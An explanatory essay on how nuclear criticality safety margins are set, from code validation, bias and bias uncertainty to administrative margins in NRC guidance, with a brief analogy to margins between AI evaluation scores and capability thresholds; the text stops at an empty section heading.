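# Safety margins below criticality, and whether AI capability margins can be set the same way

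## What k-effective is and what a safety margin is for

Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of engineering that prevents unwanted nuclear chain reactions. It matters wherever people handle fissile material, such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239, whose nuclei split readily when they absorb a neutron. Factories that make reactor fuel handle such material, and so do the casks and pools that hold the fuel after use. An accidental chain reaction can give a nearby worker a dangerous dose of radiation. To prevent one, engineers keep the effective neutron multiplication factor (k-effective, or k) below 1. They usually cannot measure k, so they calculate it. Because the calculation contains errors, they require the calculated value to be below 1 by some amount, called a safety margin.

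Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They want to know whether a system's abilities are below some dangerous level, but they can learn about those abilities only through imperfect tests. The nuclear problem is older and better understood.

### Counting neutrons by generation

When a slow neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the fission releases 2.42 new neutrons on average. Most of them never cause another fission. The US Department of Energy training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* follows 1,000 neutrons through one round of this process in a reactor. A few cause fissions while still fast, which brings the number up to 1,040. As the neutrons slow down, 140 leak out of the core and the fuel's uranium-238 captures another 180. A further 100 leak out as slow neutrons. Of the 620 that remain, materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the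 other 495, and the fissions that follow release 1,000 new neutrons, the same number as at the start.

The multiplication factor k is the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before. When k equals 1, the system is critical and the chain reaction continues at a steady level. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 (subcritical) and grows if k is above 1 (supercritical). Because the ratio applies to every generation, small departures from 1 compound. After 50 generations, 1,000 neutrons become about 1,105 if k is 1.002 and about 905 if k is 0.998.

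The value of k depends on the size and shape of the system, which affect leakage, on the materials in it, which affect capture, and on how much water or other light material surrounds the fuel, which affects how much the neutrons slow down. Changing any of these, deliberately or accidentally, changes k.

Engineers often give the distance from critical as reactivity, (k − 1)/k, in per cent. A system at k = 0.95 has a reactivity of about −5.3 per cent. Reactivity is nearly equal to k − 1 when k is close to 1, so k = 0.99 corresponds to about −1 per cent.

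### Why the distance from 1 matters

Fissile material always contains some stray neutrons, because some nuclei split or decay spontaneously. In a subcritical system, each stray neutron starts a chain that dies out but can include many neutrons. One neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after, and so on. The total, counting the first, is 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

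DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* (1993) gives an example in which a steady source adds 100 neutrons every generation to a system at k = 0.6. The first 100 neutrons lead to 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22. Because the source keeps adding 100 each generation, the total builds up to a constant level of 250. The reactor-physics notes at nuceng.ca (2004) describe a subcritical core as an amplifier of its source, with a gain of 1/(1 − k).

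| k | Reactivity | Total neutrons per source neutron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −67% | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | −5.3% | 20 |
| 0.98 | −2.0% | 50 |
| 0.99 | −1.0% | 100 |
| 1.00 | 0 | no finite total |

The gain climbs slowly at first, then very steeply as k approaches 1. In DOE's *Effect of Reactivity Changes on Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a source of 1,000 neutrons a second sustains a neutron level of 2,500 at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986. In a worked example from *Subcritical Multiplication*, in the same handbook, which starts much closer to critical, halving the reactivity from −1 to −0.5 per cent roughly doubles the reading on a neutron counter, from 42 to 83 counts a second.

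Multiplying a few stray neutrons is usually not dangerous in itself, but the same error in k matters more the closer k is to 1. Suppose the calculated k is 0.02 too low. If the calculated value is 0.60, the true total per source neutron is 2.6 where the engineer expected 2.5, and the difference doesn't matter. At a calculated value of 0.97, the true total is 100 where the engineer expected 33. At 0.99, the system is actually supercritical, and the formula no longer applies.

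### The physical k and the calculated k

The physical k is a property of the system itself, while the calculated k comes from a computer code. The code's error for any one system is the calculated k minus the physical k. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in staff guidance issued with its *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) that finding the error takes both numbers, and that for most systems only the calculated one is available. The exception is the critical experiment, a laboratory assembly that experimenters bring to the point where the chain reaction just sustains itself. Its physical k is known to be about 1, the value that defines criticality, whereas a storage tank in a factory has no such reference value.

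Measurements of k in a subcritical system can be useful, but they are estimates too. Detectors count neutrons, and an experimenter needs a model of the system to work back from the count to k, so the answer depends partly on the model. Saracco, Borreani and colleagues (2017), in *A useful observable for estimating keff in fast subcritical systems*, call k "not directly measurable" for this reason. The standard techniques also don't always measure k itself. Shi, Zhu and Tao (2005) compared two methods on an assembly of uranium solution and concluded that the one based on source multiplication measures a related quantity, the multiplication factor in the presence of an outside source. At the Kyoto University Critical Assembly, Pyeon, Misawa and colleagues, in *Subcriticality Measurements in Accelerator-Driven System at Kyoto University Critical Assembly*, found that the measured subcriticality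 varied with the positions of the detector and the neutron source.

Another, more basic obstacle is that many of the conditions a safety engineer has to judge are hypothetical. The engineer usually needs to know whether a tank would stay subcritical after a flood or a loading mistake, as well as whether it is subcritical today. Nobody will flood the tank to test this.

k therefore has to be calculated. A typical code follows simulated neutrons through a description of the system and looks up, at each collision, how likely the neutron is to scatter, be captured or cause a fission. *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, a 2025 technical report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the NRC, attributes errors in the result to approximations in the simulation, errors in the measured probabilities and simplifications in how the data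 files store them. With modern codes, errors in the measured probabilities usually matter most. The NRC's 2006 guidance put the accuracy of these probabilities at no better than 1 to 2 per cent in general. An error of that size in the data need not produce an equal error in k, but it is large enough to take seriously when k = 0.98 is only 0.02 below critical.

### Two settings for a margin

Fuel in a factory, on a truck or in a storage pool must never become critical. eCFR's *§ 70.61 Performance requirements*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires all nuclear processes at US fuel facilities to stay subcritical "under normal and credible abnormal conditions", with a margin that the regulator has approved. The rule treats criticality as something to prevent in its own right, separately from the harm it might do. The NRC staff's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements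 and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) explains why. Other parts of the rule limit the radiation dose that an accident may cause, and a company could in principle meet a dose limit with thick shielding while tolerating the occasional chain reaction behind it. The separate requirement rules this out, so the margin must keep k below 1 however well people are shielded.

For spent fuel in storage, NRC's *§ 72.124 Criteria for nuclear criticality safety* (1988) adds two requirements. Safety margins must be "commensurate with the uncertainties in the data and methods" used in the calculations, and a criticality accident must not be possible unless at least two unlikely, independent changes in the facility's conditions have occurred.

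A power reactor is different because it works only at k = 1, so k can't be kept well below 1 at all times. *Neutron multiplication factor*, a University of Idaho introduction for students, explains that operators adjust k to hold the reactor critical at the power they have chosen. Safety here depends on whether the plant can always bring k back below 1 and keep it there. The allowance that engineers keep for this purpose is the shutdown margin.

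eCFR's *§ 53.440 Design requirements*, which applies to commercial nuclear plants, covers both settings. The reactor must be able to reach and hold a subcritical state, both in normal operation and after the accidents its designers have to consider. If the plant has no monitoring system that can detect criticality, k for fuel elsewhere on the site must stay below 0.95, with 95 per cent probability at 95 per cent confidence, under the storage and handling conditions that make it highest. At 0.95, each stray neutron leads to 20 in total. The limit is stated statistically because this k is an estimate.

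### Distance in k and distance in the real world

A low k alone does not make a process safe. In its 2006 guidance, the NRC distinguishes two margins that are easy to confuse. The margin of subcriticality is the difference between a system's actual k and the k at which it would be critical. The margin of safety is the difference between the actual value of a physical parameter, such as the amount of water present, and the value at which the system would be critical.

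The agency's first example is a vessel that stores uranium dioxide powder. When the powder is dry, the vessel is subcritical, and its k may be far below 1. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones do, so adding water alone may make the vessel critical. The vessel's margin of safety may therefore be small even though its margin of subcriticality is large. The second example is natural uranium in ordinary water, which can have a k close to 1 but never above it. The uranium contains too little uranium-235, and the water and uranium-238 capture too many neutrons, for the reaction to sustain itself even in a system so large that no neutrons leaked out. This system has a small margin of subcriticality but a very large margin of safety, because no credible change leads to criticality.

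A system's k shows how close it is to criticality now, but not how fast k would change if something in the building changed, or how likely that is. Ranking these two systems by k alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

The upper subcritical limit is the highest calculated k that regulators will accept as subcritical. When they set it, they subtract an extra margin to cover doubt about the calculation. According to the NRC, this margin is not meant to cover how well a plant controls its processes. Other safeguards, like the rule about two independent changes, deal with events such as a broken pipe above the powder vessel. Companies can also set a margin directly in physical terms. Under its 2005 guidance, the NRC accepts limits at some fraction of a parameter's critical value, provided it has approved the approach.

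### The same problem in AI

An AI model's capability is what it can do at some kind of task when people set it up to do its best. A model is a very large collection of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can read its capability directly from those numbers. Developers therefore run evaluations, in which they give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and score the results. Many developers also define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or restrictions on who may use it.

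An evaluation score is an estimate of capability, much as a calculated k is an estimate of the physical k. Some of the error comes from sampling. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, its success rate on tasks of that kind is 60 per cent, give or take about ten points. Some comes from the tasks, which stand in for a real activity that testers cannot or will not stage. Error also comes from elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model's best performance. They can reword the instructions, provide software tools, allow more attempts or train the model further on similar tasks, and each of these may raise the score. Too little effort leaves an elicitation gap between the model's measured performance and the best it could have achieved. This gap is dangerous because it makes the model look less capable than it is, just as underestimating k makes a system look further below criticality than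 it is.

A developer who takes these errors seriously and expects further training to change the model's abilities has a reason to act before the score reaches the threshold. The distance between the score at which the developer acts and the threshold is a capability margin. Nuclear engineers have a great advantage in setting their margins because they can test a computer code on laboratory assemblies whose true k they already know and measure its error. Whether nuclear margins can inform capability margins depends largely on whether AI testing has an equivalent of those assemblies.

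## How the error in a k-effective calculation is measured

Engineers measure the error in a criticality code through validation, in which they run the code on many critical experiments that resemble the system of interest and compare the calculated k with the known value. The bias is the average error, and it is negative when the calculated k is too low. The bias uncertainty is a statistical allowance for how far the error in a new system may lie from that average.

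The NRC's 2025 report on validation, written at Oak Ridge, describes a sequence of steps. The analyst characterises the system, chooses similar experiments, calculates k for each one, compares the results with the measured values, and derives the bias and its uncertainty. These values apply only to calculations run with the same version of the code, nuclear data, settings, computer and operating system. A new version of the code always needs a new validation.

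### Describing the system and choosing experiments

The analyst starts by identifying the system's materials, its geometry and the energies of its neutrons, under normal and credible abnormal conditions. Energy matters because the code uses different nuclear data for fast neutrons than for slow ones. In the standard handbook of experiments, a system is thermal if most of its fissions come from neutrons below 0.625 electronvolts (eV), and fast if most come from neutrons above 100,000 eV. Adding water to a dry powder can shift the neutron energies so much that the wet and dry conditions need separate validations.

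Experimenters have run and documented thousands of critical experiments, mostly for purposes different from those of today's analysts. The most complete collection is the *International Handbook of Evaluated Criticality Safety Benchmark Experiments*, whose reviewers check each description independently. NRC's 2001 *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* reserves the word "benchmark" for experiments that have passed peer review and are described in enough detail for qualified people to model them consistently. Analysts may use other experiments, but must allow for larger and perhaps unstated errors.

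For decades analysts picked benchmark experiments by judging how closely their characteristics matched those of the system being analysed. They looked for the same fissile material in a similar chemical form, a similar ratio of hydrogen to fuel, the same kinds of absorber and reflector, and similar neutron energies. An experiment was a poor choice if it contained a material that could affect the bias and the system didn't, or if the system contained one and the experiment didn't.

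Validations today commonly use ten to several hundred experiments, but adding more can hide the bias that matters if they are dissimilar. Analysts may drop a result if they have a physical reason to distrust it or think it irrelevant. According to the NRC's 2025 report, dropping one just to get a less restrictive limit is always inappropriate.

### Where the errors come from

When a calculated k differs from a measured one, the cause may be the nuclear data, the code or the experiment itself.

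The nuclear data are the measured probabilities that the code looks up at each collision. Errors in these data usually matter most, and the errors are systematic. If the data overstate how often uranium-238 captures neutrons of a certain energy, every calculation that depends on that number will be off in the same direction. Two systems that rely on the same data should therefore have similar biases, which makes validation possible.

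Approximations in the code, such as dividing the system into a mesh or grouping neutron energies into bands, can also shift the result. Codes that follow simulated neutrons one at a time also have a random error, which the analyst can shrink by simulating more neutrons. In *Comparative Analysis of Standard and Advanced USL Methodologies for Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Seo, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues reduced this error to about 0.0001 in k.

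Experiments have errors too, because nobody knows their dimensions and materials exactly. If a batch of fuel contained an unrecorded impurity, the calculation would disagree with the measurement even if the code and data were perfect, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the difference to the code. The people who evaluate the experiments therefore estimate an uncertainty for each one.

### From individual errors to a bias

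The real k of a benchmark experiment may differ slightly from 1, and so may the k of the simplified model that analysts calculate. To correct for this, they divide the calculated k by the expected value for that model. The result is the normalised k, and the bias follows from its average:

bias = mean normalised k − 1

The bias uncertainty needs a measure of spread. Analysts combine the scatter of the normalised values around their mean, s, with the average uncertainty of the individual experiments and calculations, u:

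pooled standard deviation = √(s² + u²)

bias uncertainty = K × pooled standard deviation

K is a tolerance factor, a multiplier that depends on the number of experiments. An example in the NRC's 2025 report uses 52 experiments on solutions of highly enriched uranium. The mean normalised k, weighted towards the better-measured experiments, is 0.99666, so the bias is −0.00334. The scatter is 0.00374 and the average uncertainty is 0.00411, which combine to 0.00555. For 52 experiments K is 2.055, and multiplying 0.00555 by K gives a bias uncertainty of 0.0114. This uncertainty is more than three times the size of the bias, and together they come to about 0.015.

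Sometimes the bias is positive, meaning that the code overestimates k on average. Subtracting the bias would allow a higher calculated k, but if the analyst had overestimated it, the allowance for error would be too small. The NRC has generally refused this correction, so analysts set a positive bias to zero.

The calculation must use the spread of the individual experimental results, not the standard error of their average. The new system is a single case, and its error may differ from the average as much as any single experiment's does. The standard error shrinks as experiments accumulate, and with 100 experiments it is only a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual results. Using the standard error instead is an easy mistake, and the NRC issued a notice about it in 2011.

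### What 95/95 means

Analysts usually choose K to meet a standard called 95/95, which requires 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of all systems of this kind have a normalised k above the mean minus the bias uncertainty. The confidence requirement allows for the possibility that a small set of experiments happens to agree with the code unusually well.

If the errors followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and the analyst knew it exactly, K would be 1.645. It is larger in practice, because the analyst has to estimate the distribution from a limited number of experiments:

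| Number of experiments | K |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.911 |
| 20 | 2.396 |
| 50 | 2.065 |
| 100 | 1.927 |
| 250 | 1.815 |

Going from 10 experiments to 50 cuts K by 29 per cent, but going from 50 to 250 cuts it by only another 12 per cent. No number of experiments brings K below 1.645, because the error does vary from system to system. Even when all the assumptions behind 95/95 hold, as many as one system in twenty may have an error larger than the allowance, which is one reason regulators also require an administrative margin.

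These values of K assume normally distributed errors. Analysts worry about a long tail on the low side, because the code would then sometimes underestimate k by far more than its usual error suggests. Standard statistical tests are poor at detecting this in small samples. For the NRC's 2025 report, the Oak Ridge team simulated skewed and broadened distributions in which the usual limit covers only 90 per cent of systems instead of 95. With 50 experiments, six common tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level detected the problem between 6 and 14 per cent of the time. With 250 experiments, they detected it between 13 and 53 per cent of the time. The team therefore recommends looking at plots of the data as well.

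### A method that assumes no distribution

If analysts can't defend the normal assumption, they can use the lowest results in the sample instead of a multiple of the spread. Suppose that 5 per cent of all systems have a normalised k below some level. The chance that n independent experiments all land above that level is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent when n is 59. With 59 experiments, the analyst can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at least one fell in the lowest 5 per cent, and so that at least 95 per cent of systems exceed the lowest result. With 93 experiments, the analyst may use the second-lowest result.

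With 30 experiments, the confidence is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or only about 78.5 per cent. Analysts compensate by adding an extra margin of 0.02 in k when the confidence is between 70 and 80 per cent, and 0.01 when it is between 80 and 90 per cent. At 40 per cent or less, they need more data.

These are rough steps. Two more experiments would raise the confidence above 80 per cent and cut the penalty from 0.02 to 0.01. The Oak Ridge team acknowledges that the original sources give no basis for the values, but believes they are conservative because they are large compared with the biases of modern codes. The 0.02 penalty is indeed larger than the whole allowance of 0.015 for the uranium solutions above.

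### When the bias changes with neutron energy

A single average is misleading if the error varies systematically between kinds of system. The NRC's 2025 report recommends looking for such trends first, and treating the experiments as one group only if there are none.

Its first worked example uses 180 experiments on uranium-233, nearly all of them solutions. The Oak Ridge team plotted the normalised k of each against the average energy of the neutrons causing fission, on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line. With more weight on the better-measured experiments, the line is

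normalised k = 0.9917 − 0.0047 × ln(energy in eV)

The slope is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its test statistic is 13.3 and anything above 1.97 is significant. The code slightly overestimates k-effective for slow neutrons and increasingly underestimates it for faster ones.

The team then calculated allowances for three hypothetical systems. The uncertainties come from a formula in the 2001 guide (NUREG/CR-6698) that defines a band below the fitted line.

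| Average energy | Bias | Bias uncertainty | Combined allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 eV | 0 | 0.01556 | 0.01556 |
| 1 eV | −0.00830 | 0.01577 | 0.02407 |
| 50 eV | −0.02675 | 0.01958 | 0.04633 |

At 0.05 eV the line gives a positive bias of 0.0058, which the team set to zero. The allowance grows by 0.031 between the first system and the last. Bias accounts for 0.027 of this, or 87 per cent, and uncertainty for 0.004.

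The small growth in the uncertainty is suspect because the experiments stop at 10.1 eV and the last system is at 50 eV. The formula for the uncertainty band has two parts. One covers the scatter of the experiments around the line and is about 0.0136 at every energy. The other covers possible small error in the line's position and grows from about 0.002 at 0.05 eV to 0.006 at 50 eV. Neither covers the possibility that the trend is not straight beyond the data. At higher energies the calculation depends more on nuclear data that these experiments barely tested, and those data may be less accurate.

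The same report advises keeping extrapolation below 10 per cent of the range and running calculations to check that nothing changes abruptly over the extrapolated interval. Under the NRC's 2001 guide, even an extrapolation of 5 to 10 per cent needs extra margin. Fifty eV is far outside both limits, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The figure of 0.0463 therefore illustrates the arithmetic, and an analyst would need further evidence before relying on it.

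The choice of statistical method also matters more at the edge. For the system at 50 eV, giving every experiment equal weight raises the allowance to 0.052, while another accepted formula for the band lowers it to 0.040. If the analyst ignored the trend and used the distribution-free method on all 180 experiments, the allowance would be 0.031 for every system. This is twice the allowance from the fitted line at 0.05 eV and about two thirds of it at 50 eV.

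### Where a measured bias applies

The area of applicability of a measured bias is the range of materials, neutron energies and geometries over which an analyst may use it. The analyst risks error by extrapolating beyond this area or, less obviously, by drawing it too broadly.

The NRC's 2025 report gives the example of a plant that handles highly enriched uranium both as metal and in solution. The code needs to be validated separately for each. The chain reaction in metal runs on fast neutrons and the one in solution on slow neutrons, so the two calculations use almost entirely different parts of the nuclear data. The average error is −0.0038 for the solution experiments and +0.0012 for the metal ones. Pooling the experiments gives an average error of −0.0013, which is about a third of the correction needed for the solution calculations.

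A trend line does not necessarily solve the problem. The Oak Ridge team fitted one to the same two groups, plotting bias against average neutron energy alone, and used it to predict the bias for an experiment on a solution in heavy water. The line predicted a bias of −0.0022, but the actual error was −0.0125. The prediction was an interpolation, because the experiment's average neutron energy of 13.4 eV lies between those of the metal and the ordinary solutions. However, heavy water contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, and the calculation depends on deuterium data that the other experiments did not test.

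Adding a few heavy-water experiments to the pool would hardly help, because the many other experiments would still dominate the average. An analyst needs either enough relevant experiments to validate the feature separately or an additional margin to cover the missing validation.

### Measuring similarity directly

One system's bias can help estimate another's because the two calculations share nuclear data, so analysts want to measure how much they share. Methods for doing this have developed over the past 25 years. A code first calculates the sensitivity of k to each piece of nuclear data, which is the percentage change in k when that piece of data changes by 1 per cent. It then combines the sensitivities with published estimates of the uncertainty in each piece of data to calculate how much each contributes to the uncertainty in k.

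The similarity coefficient, c_k, compares the results for two systems. Perfetti, Busch and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Sensitivity/Uncertainty-Based Upper Subcritical Limit Estimates*, define it as

c_k = σ₁₂² / (σ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the uncertainties in k that the nuclear data cause in each system, and σ₁₂² is the covariance, the part that the systems have in common. It works like an ordinary correlation coefficient. A value of 1 means that any error in the data would push the two values of k in the same direction and in a fixed proportion. A value near 0 means that an experiment reveals almost nothing about the new system, however alike the two may look.

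For fuel facilities, the NRC in 2006 described a c_k above 0.95 as "a very high degree of similarity" and one above 0.90 as "a high degree of similarity". In practice, Oak Ridge has called experiments above 0.9 similar and those between 0.8 and 0.9 marginal, and Seo and colleagues report that it discourages using anything lower. The 2025 report presents these numbers more as a record of past practice than as rules, and recommends judging an acceptable value separately for each application. A companion report for the NRC, *Sensitivity/Uncertainty Methods for Nuclear Criticality Safety Validation* (Marshall, Greene and colleagues, 2025), reviews the guidance issued between 1999 and 2015 and recommends how to calculate sensitivities, confirm their accuracy, assess similarity and estimate margins for gaps in the experiments.

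There are good reasons not to rely on a fixed cut-off for the coefficient, c_k. It depends on estimates of how uncertain the nuclear data are, and these are less mature than the data themselves. After one update to the estimates, none of a group of mixed uranium and plutonium experiments reached 0.8 for a spent-fuel system, though some had before. Under a later set of estimates, some qualified again, although neither the experiments nor the fuel had changed. The method can also undervalue a strong neutron absorber. It absorbs nearly every slow neutron that reaches it, so a small change in its data barely alters k, and its contribution to c_k is small even where safety depends on it.

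Another limitation is mathematical. Seo and colleagues picture a system's sensitivities as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each piece of nuclear data. The coefficient compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. If an experiment's arrow points in exactly the same direction as the new system's but is half as long, the experiment scores a perfect 1 even though its bias is half as large. Averaging the biases of highly similar experiments can therefore give the wrong answer. They note that most methods in use, including the standard ones above, do not correct for this.

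### When few experiments are similar

New reactor designs and fuels may have few close matches among existing experiments. *Estimating Code Biases for Criticality Safety Applications with Few Relevant Benchmarks* (Perfetti and Rearden, 2019) compares three ways of predicting the bias in such cases. USLSTATS fits a line to the errors of the available experiments against their c_k and extends it to 1, where an experiment would share all of the new system's uncertainty. Whisper gives more weight to similar experiments and estimates the worst likely bias rather than the average one. TSURFER adjusts the nuclear data, within their uncertainties, until the calculations agree better with the experiments, and then calculates how much the adjustments change k for the new system.

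Perfetti and Rearden tested the methods on several critical experiments whose biases were known and on cases from a blind study. They judged each method on its accuracy and on whether its predictions stayed steady when they changed the model, the estimates of data uncertainty or the set of available experiments. Steadiness matters because an analyst with few benchmarks can't easily check a prediction against others.

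The comparison did not settle which method to trust. Perfetti and colleagues later applied all three to a hypothetical case from the American standard on validation, involving uranium waste that is normally dry but might become wet. This case had a reasonable supply of similar experiments, and the methods still disagreed. These are the allowances that each one subtracts from 1, before any administrative margin:

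| Method | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| USLSTATS | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| TSURFER | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Whisper | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Whisper's figures are higher by design. TSURFER's are low because the adjustment removed 80 to 90 per cent of the uncertainty from the nuclear data. If Perfetti and colleagues had used the uncertainty from before the adjustment, TSURFER's allowances would have been 0.022 and 0.034, about four and seven times as large. An analyst who accepts the low figures is therefore trusting that the adjustment corrected the right data. Nobody has built the hypothetical system and measured its k, so the exercise could not show which allowance was closest to the truth, and Perfetti and colleagues did not say which method was best.

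The Oak Ridge team concluded in the NRC's 2025 report that analysts should not yet use data adjustment as the main way to set a bias. One reason is that the method requires analysts to know how much of their error the experiments share.

### Experiments that share their errors

Experimenters usually run experiments in series. Once they have fuel, equipment and a procedure, they vary one feature at a time, adjusting something else to bring the assembly back to critical. This is cheaper than starting over each time and shows clearly what each change does. But because the experiments share the same fuel, they all have the same error if it contains slightly more uranium-235 than recorded.

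The standard formulas all assume that the experiments are independent. Ten measurements on the same fuel contain less information than ten on different fuels, so treating them as independent makes the bias uncertainty too small. If 50 experiments contain only as much independent information as 10, an analyst who counts all 50 would use a K of 2.065 instead of 2.911, and the bias uncertainty should be about 40 per cent larger. A shared error can also shift the bias itself, but an effect on the uncertainty is much more likely, according to the NRC's 2025 report.

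There is no agreed correction. Analysts working from the same description of an experiment series have calculated widely different correlations. The main safeguard is the American standard's advice to draw benchmarks from several independent series, which isn't always possible.

The uranium-233 example has this weakness at higher energies, where it matters most. Of its 29 experiments above 2 eV, 28 belong to a single series, so most of the evidence that the code underestimates k-effective there comes from related measurements. If those measurements share an error, the fitted line includes it as if it were an error in the code and extends it to 50 eV, while the uncertainty band is as narrow as if all 180 experiments were independent.

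## How the upper subcritical limit is put together

Validation leaves the analyst with a bias and a bias uncertainty. To decide whether a tank or a storage rack is acceptable, the analyst combines these with further allowances into one number, the upper subcritical limit, and checks that the calculated k does not exceed it. The NRC's 2025 report on validation starts from 1 and works down:

limit = 1 + bias − bias uncertainty − administrative margin − margin for known gaps

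Adding the bias to 1 gives the value that the code would calculate, on average, for an exactly critical system. If the code tends to read 0.003 low, a critical system comes out at 0.997, so the calculated k has to stay below 0.997 rather than 1. The bias uncertainty allows for the code's error on a new system being worse than average. The administrative margin covers errors that nobody has identified or measured. The last term covers weaknesses that the analyst knows about but can't test, such as a material that none of the available benchmark experiments contains.

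An analyst can estimate the margin needed for missing experiments by multiplying the sensitivity of k to the untested data by the likely error in those data. FCSS-ISG-10, the NRC staff's 2006 guidance on administrative margins, describes a system in which the absorption data for boron-10 would have to fall by 50 per cent to change k by 1 per cent. A more realistic error of 3 per cent would change k by roughly 0.06 per cent, so a lack of experiments with boron would hardly matter in that system. The lack of experiments with the fission products in used fuel is more serious, and analysts add a separate penalty for it.

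The 2006 guidance takes its formula from an American standard on handling reactor fuel outside reactors. That formula has no term for known weaknesses, but it comes with a list of twelve sources of uncertainty, six in the calculation for the new system and six in the bias, ranging from manufacturing tolerances to extrapolation beyond the experiments. If an analyst leaves out any of the twelve, the administrative margin must be increased to cover it. The 2025 formula separates the allowance for known weaknesses from the allowance for unknown errors, which makes it easier to see whether either is too small.

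### How much of the limit depends on measurement

The 52 experiments on highly enriched uranium solutions gave a bias of −0.0033 and a bias uncertainty of 0.0114. With an administrative margin of 0.05 and no known gaps, the limit is

1 − 0.0033 − 0.0114 − 0.05 = 0.935

The administrative margin of 0.05 is only illustrative, since the NRC has no standard figure for highly enriched uranium. In this example, it makes up 77 per cent of the distance between the limit and 1. The next table shows how various improvements would change the limit.

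| Change | Limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9353 | – |
| Unlimited number of experiments, same scatter | 0.9375 | 0.0023 |
| Scatter and experimental uncertainty both halved | 0.9410 | 0.0057 |
| Administrative margin cut from 0.05 to 0.02 | 0.9653 | 0.0300 |

A company that wants a higher limit therefore gains little by adding experiments of the same quality. Even an unlimited number would raise the limit less than a tenth as much as the smaller administrative margin could.

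The measured part can still be large when the evidence is poor. In the uranium-233 example, the combined allowance for bias and its uncertainty grew from 0.016 for slow neutrons to 0.046 for the fastest case. With the same administrative margin of 0.05, the limit would fall from 0.934 to 0.904. That margin wouldn't automatically grow to reflect the weaker evidence at high energies, so someone would have to decide to increase it or add another margin for the gap.

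### Why overestimating k earns no credit

Analysts set a positive bias to zero so that it cannot raise the limit, as the Oak Ridge team did for the slowest neutrons in that example. The NRC staff explained in 2006 that counting a positive bias would mean "making changes in a non-conservative direction" without clearly understanding them.

A positive bias may be the net result of several errors. Suppose that errors in the uranium data raise the calculated k by 0.010 and errors in the steel data lower it by 0.004. Experiments that contain both materials will show a bias of +0.006. In a vessel where steel has three times as much effect, the steel error grows to 0.012 and the code underestimates k by 0.002. An analyst who had raised the limit by 0.006 to account for the bias would have set it 0.008 too high.

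Negative biases can also hide errors that partly cancel, but if the analyst subtracts too much for one, the plant loses some capacity and stays safe. Some positive biases are real and well understood, and by refusing credit for them the company also gives up capacity it could safely have used.

The NRC staff expect the bias to be no more than about 2 per cent, and want an explanation if it is larger, even if the analyst has already subtracted it. If nobody can explain it, they may ask for a larger administrative margin, because a code that is far off on the experiments for unknown reasons may be further off elsewhere.

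### Where 0.05 and 0.02 come from

Before 2006 the NRC had almost no guidance on choosing an administrative margin, and it had approved significantly different values for different plants. The staff wrote FCSS-ISG-10 to help reviewers judge whether a company had justified its choice. The guidance covers plants that enrich uranium or make fuel.

An administrative margin of 0.05 had generally been acceptable without detailed justification for typical plants handling low-enriched uranium. The staff told reviewers to continue accepting it if the company's validation met industry guidelines, enough of the experiments resembled the plant's processes, and the plant used no new fissile materials, unusual absorbers or unfamiliar technology. The company had to add margin for any plant conditions outside the range of the experiments. The staff gave no general figure for highly enriched uranium or plutonium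 and left reviewers to consider each case.

They also set a floor of 0.02, "under the best possible conditions". One reason was the 1 to 2 per cent uncertainty in the nuclear data. Years of validation had also shown them to expect biases and scatter of a few per cent, and users had found errors in the codes themselves that changed k by roughly 1 to 2 per cent. The staff's example was a flaw in how KENO V.a, a widely used criticality code, modelled geometric regions. The NRC issued a notice about the flaw in 2005.

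The floor is therefore about as large as one of the bigger errors already found. Suppose a system sits exactly at its limit and the allowances for bias are just sufficient. If the code had an undiscovered error of 0.02, the system would be critical with an administrative margin of 0.02 and 0.03 below critical with a margin of 0.05. Under the guidance, the administrative margin should also be large compared with known uncertainties in the data and limitations of the method. A margin of 0.02 meets that principle only if most of the uncertainty in the data does not carry through to k, or if validation has already accounted for it.

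The 2015 revision of NRC's *Standard Review Plan for Fuel Cycle Facilities License Applications* includes the 2006 text almost word for word as an appendix, with the same 0.05 and 0.02 and the same reasons for them. A few of the small changes reduce the reviewer's work. For example, reviewers using the 2006 text had to consider all parameters that could measurably affect the bias, while those using the 2015 version have to consider only those that "can reasonably be expected to significantly affect" it.

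### Conservative models

A company that wants an administrative margin below 0.05 has to justify it to the NRC. The most straightforward justification is that its computer models already overestimate k. For example, an analyst might assume that a solution is always at the concentration that gives the highest k, or leave out the steel in a vessel wall, which would absorb some neutrons. Common practices like these raise the calculated k by at least several per cent.

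For a system whose calculated k is right at the limit, the NRC guidance gives the true distance from critical as

margin of subcriticality ≥ administrative margin + modelling conservatism

A plant with an administrative margin of 0.02 and 0.03 of dependable conservatism in its models is as far from critical as a plant with a margin of 0.05 and no conservatism in its models. Reviewers can therefore approve a smaller administrative margin fairly easily if the sum of the two stays the same. Other arguments for reducing the margin are less directly related to its numerical value.

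To justify a smaller margin, the company can count only conservatism beyond the worst credible conditions, which include manufacturing tolerances. If a vessel's wall thickness varies, assuming the least favourable thickness does not count, because it is part of describing the vessel correctly. The conservatism must also be present in every process to which the smaller margin applies and last for the life of the plant. Reviewers may make it a condition of the licence, because otherwise an engineer could later replace a cautious model with a realistic one and remove the protection that justified the smaller margin.

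### Close experiments and independent knowledge

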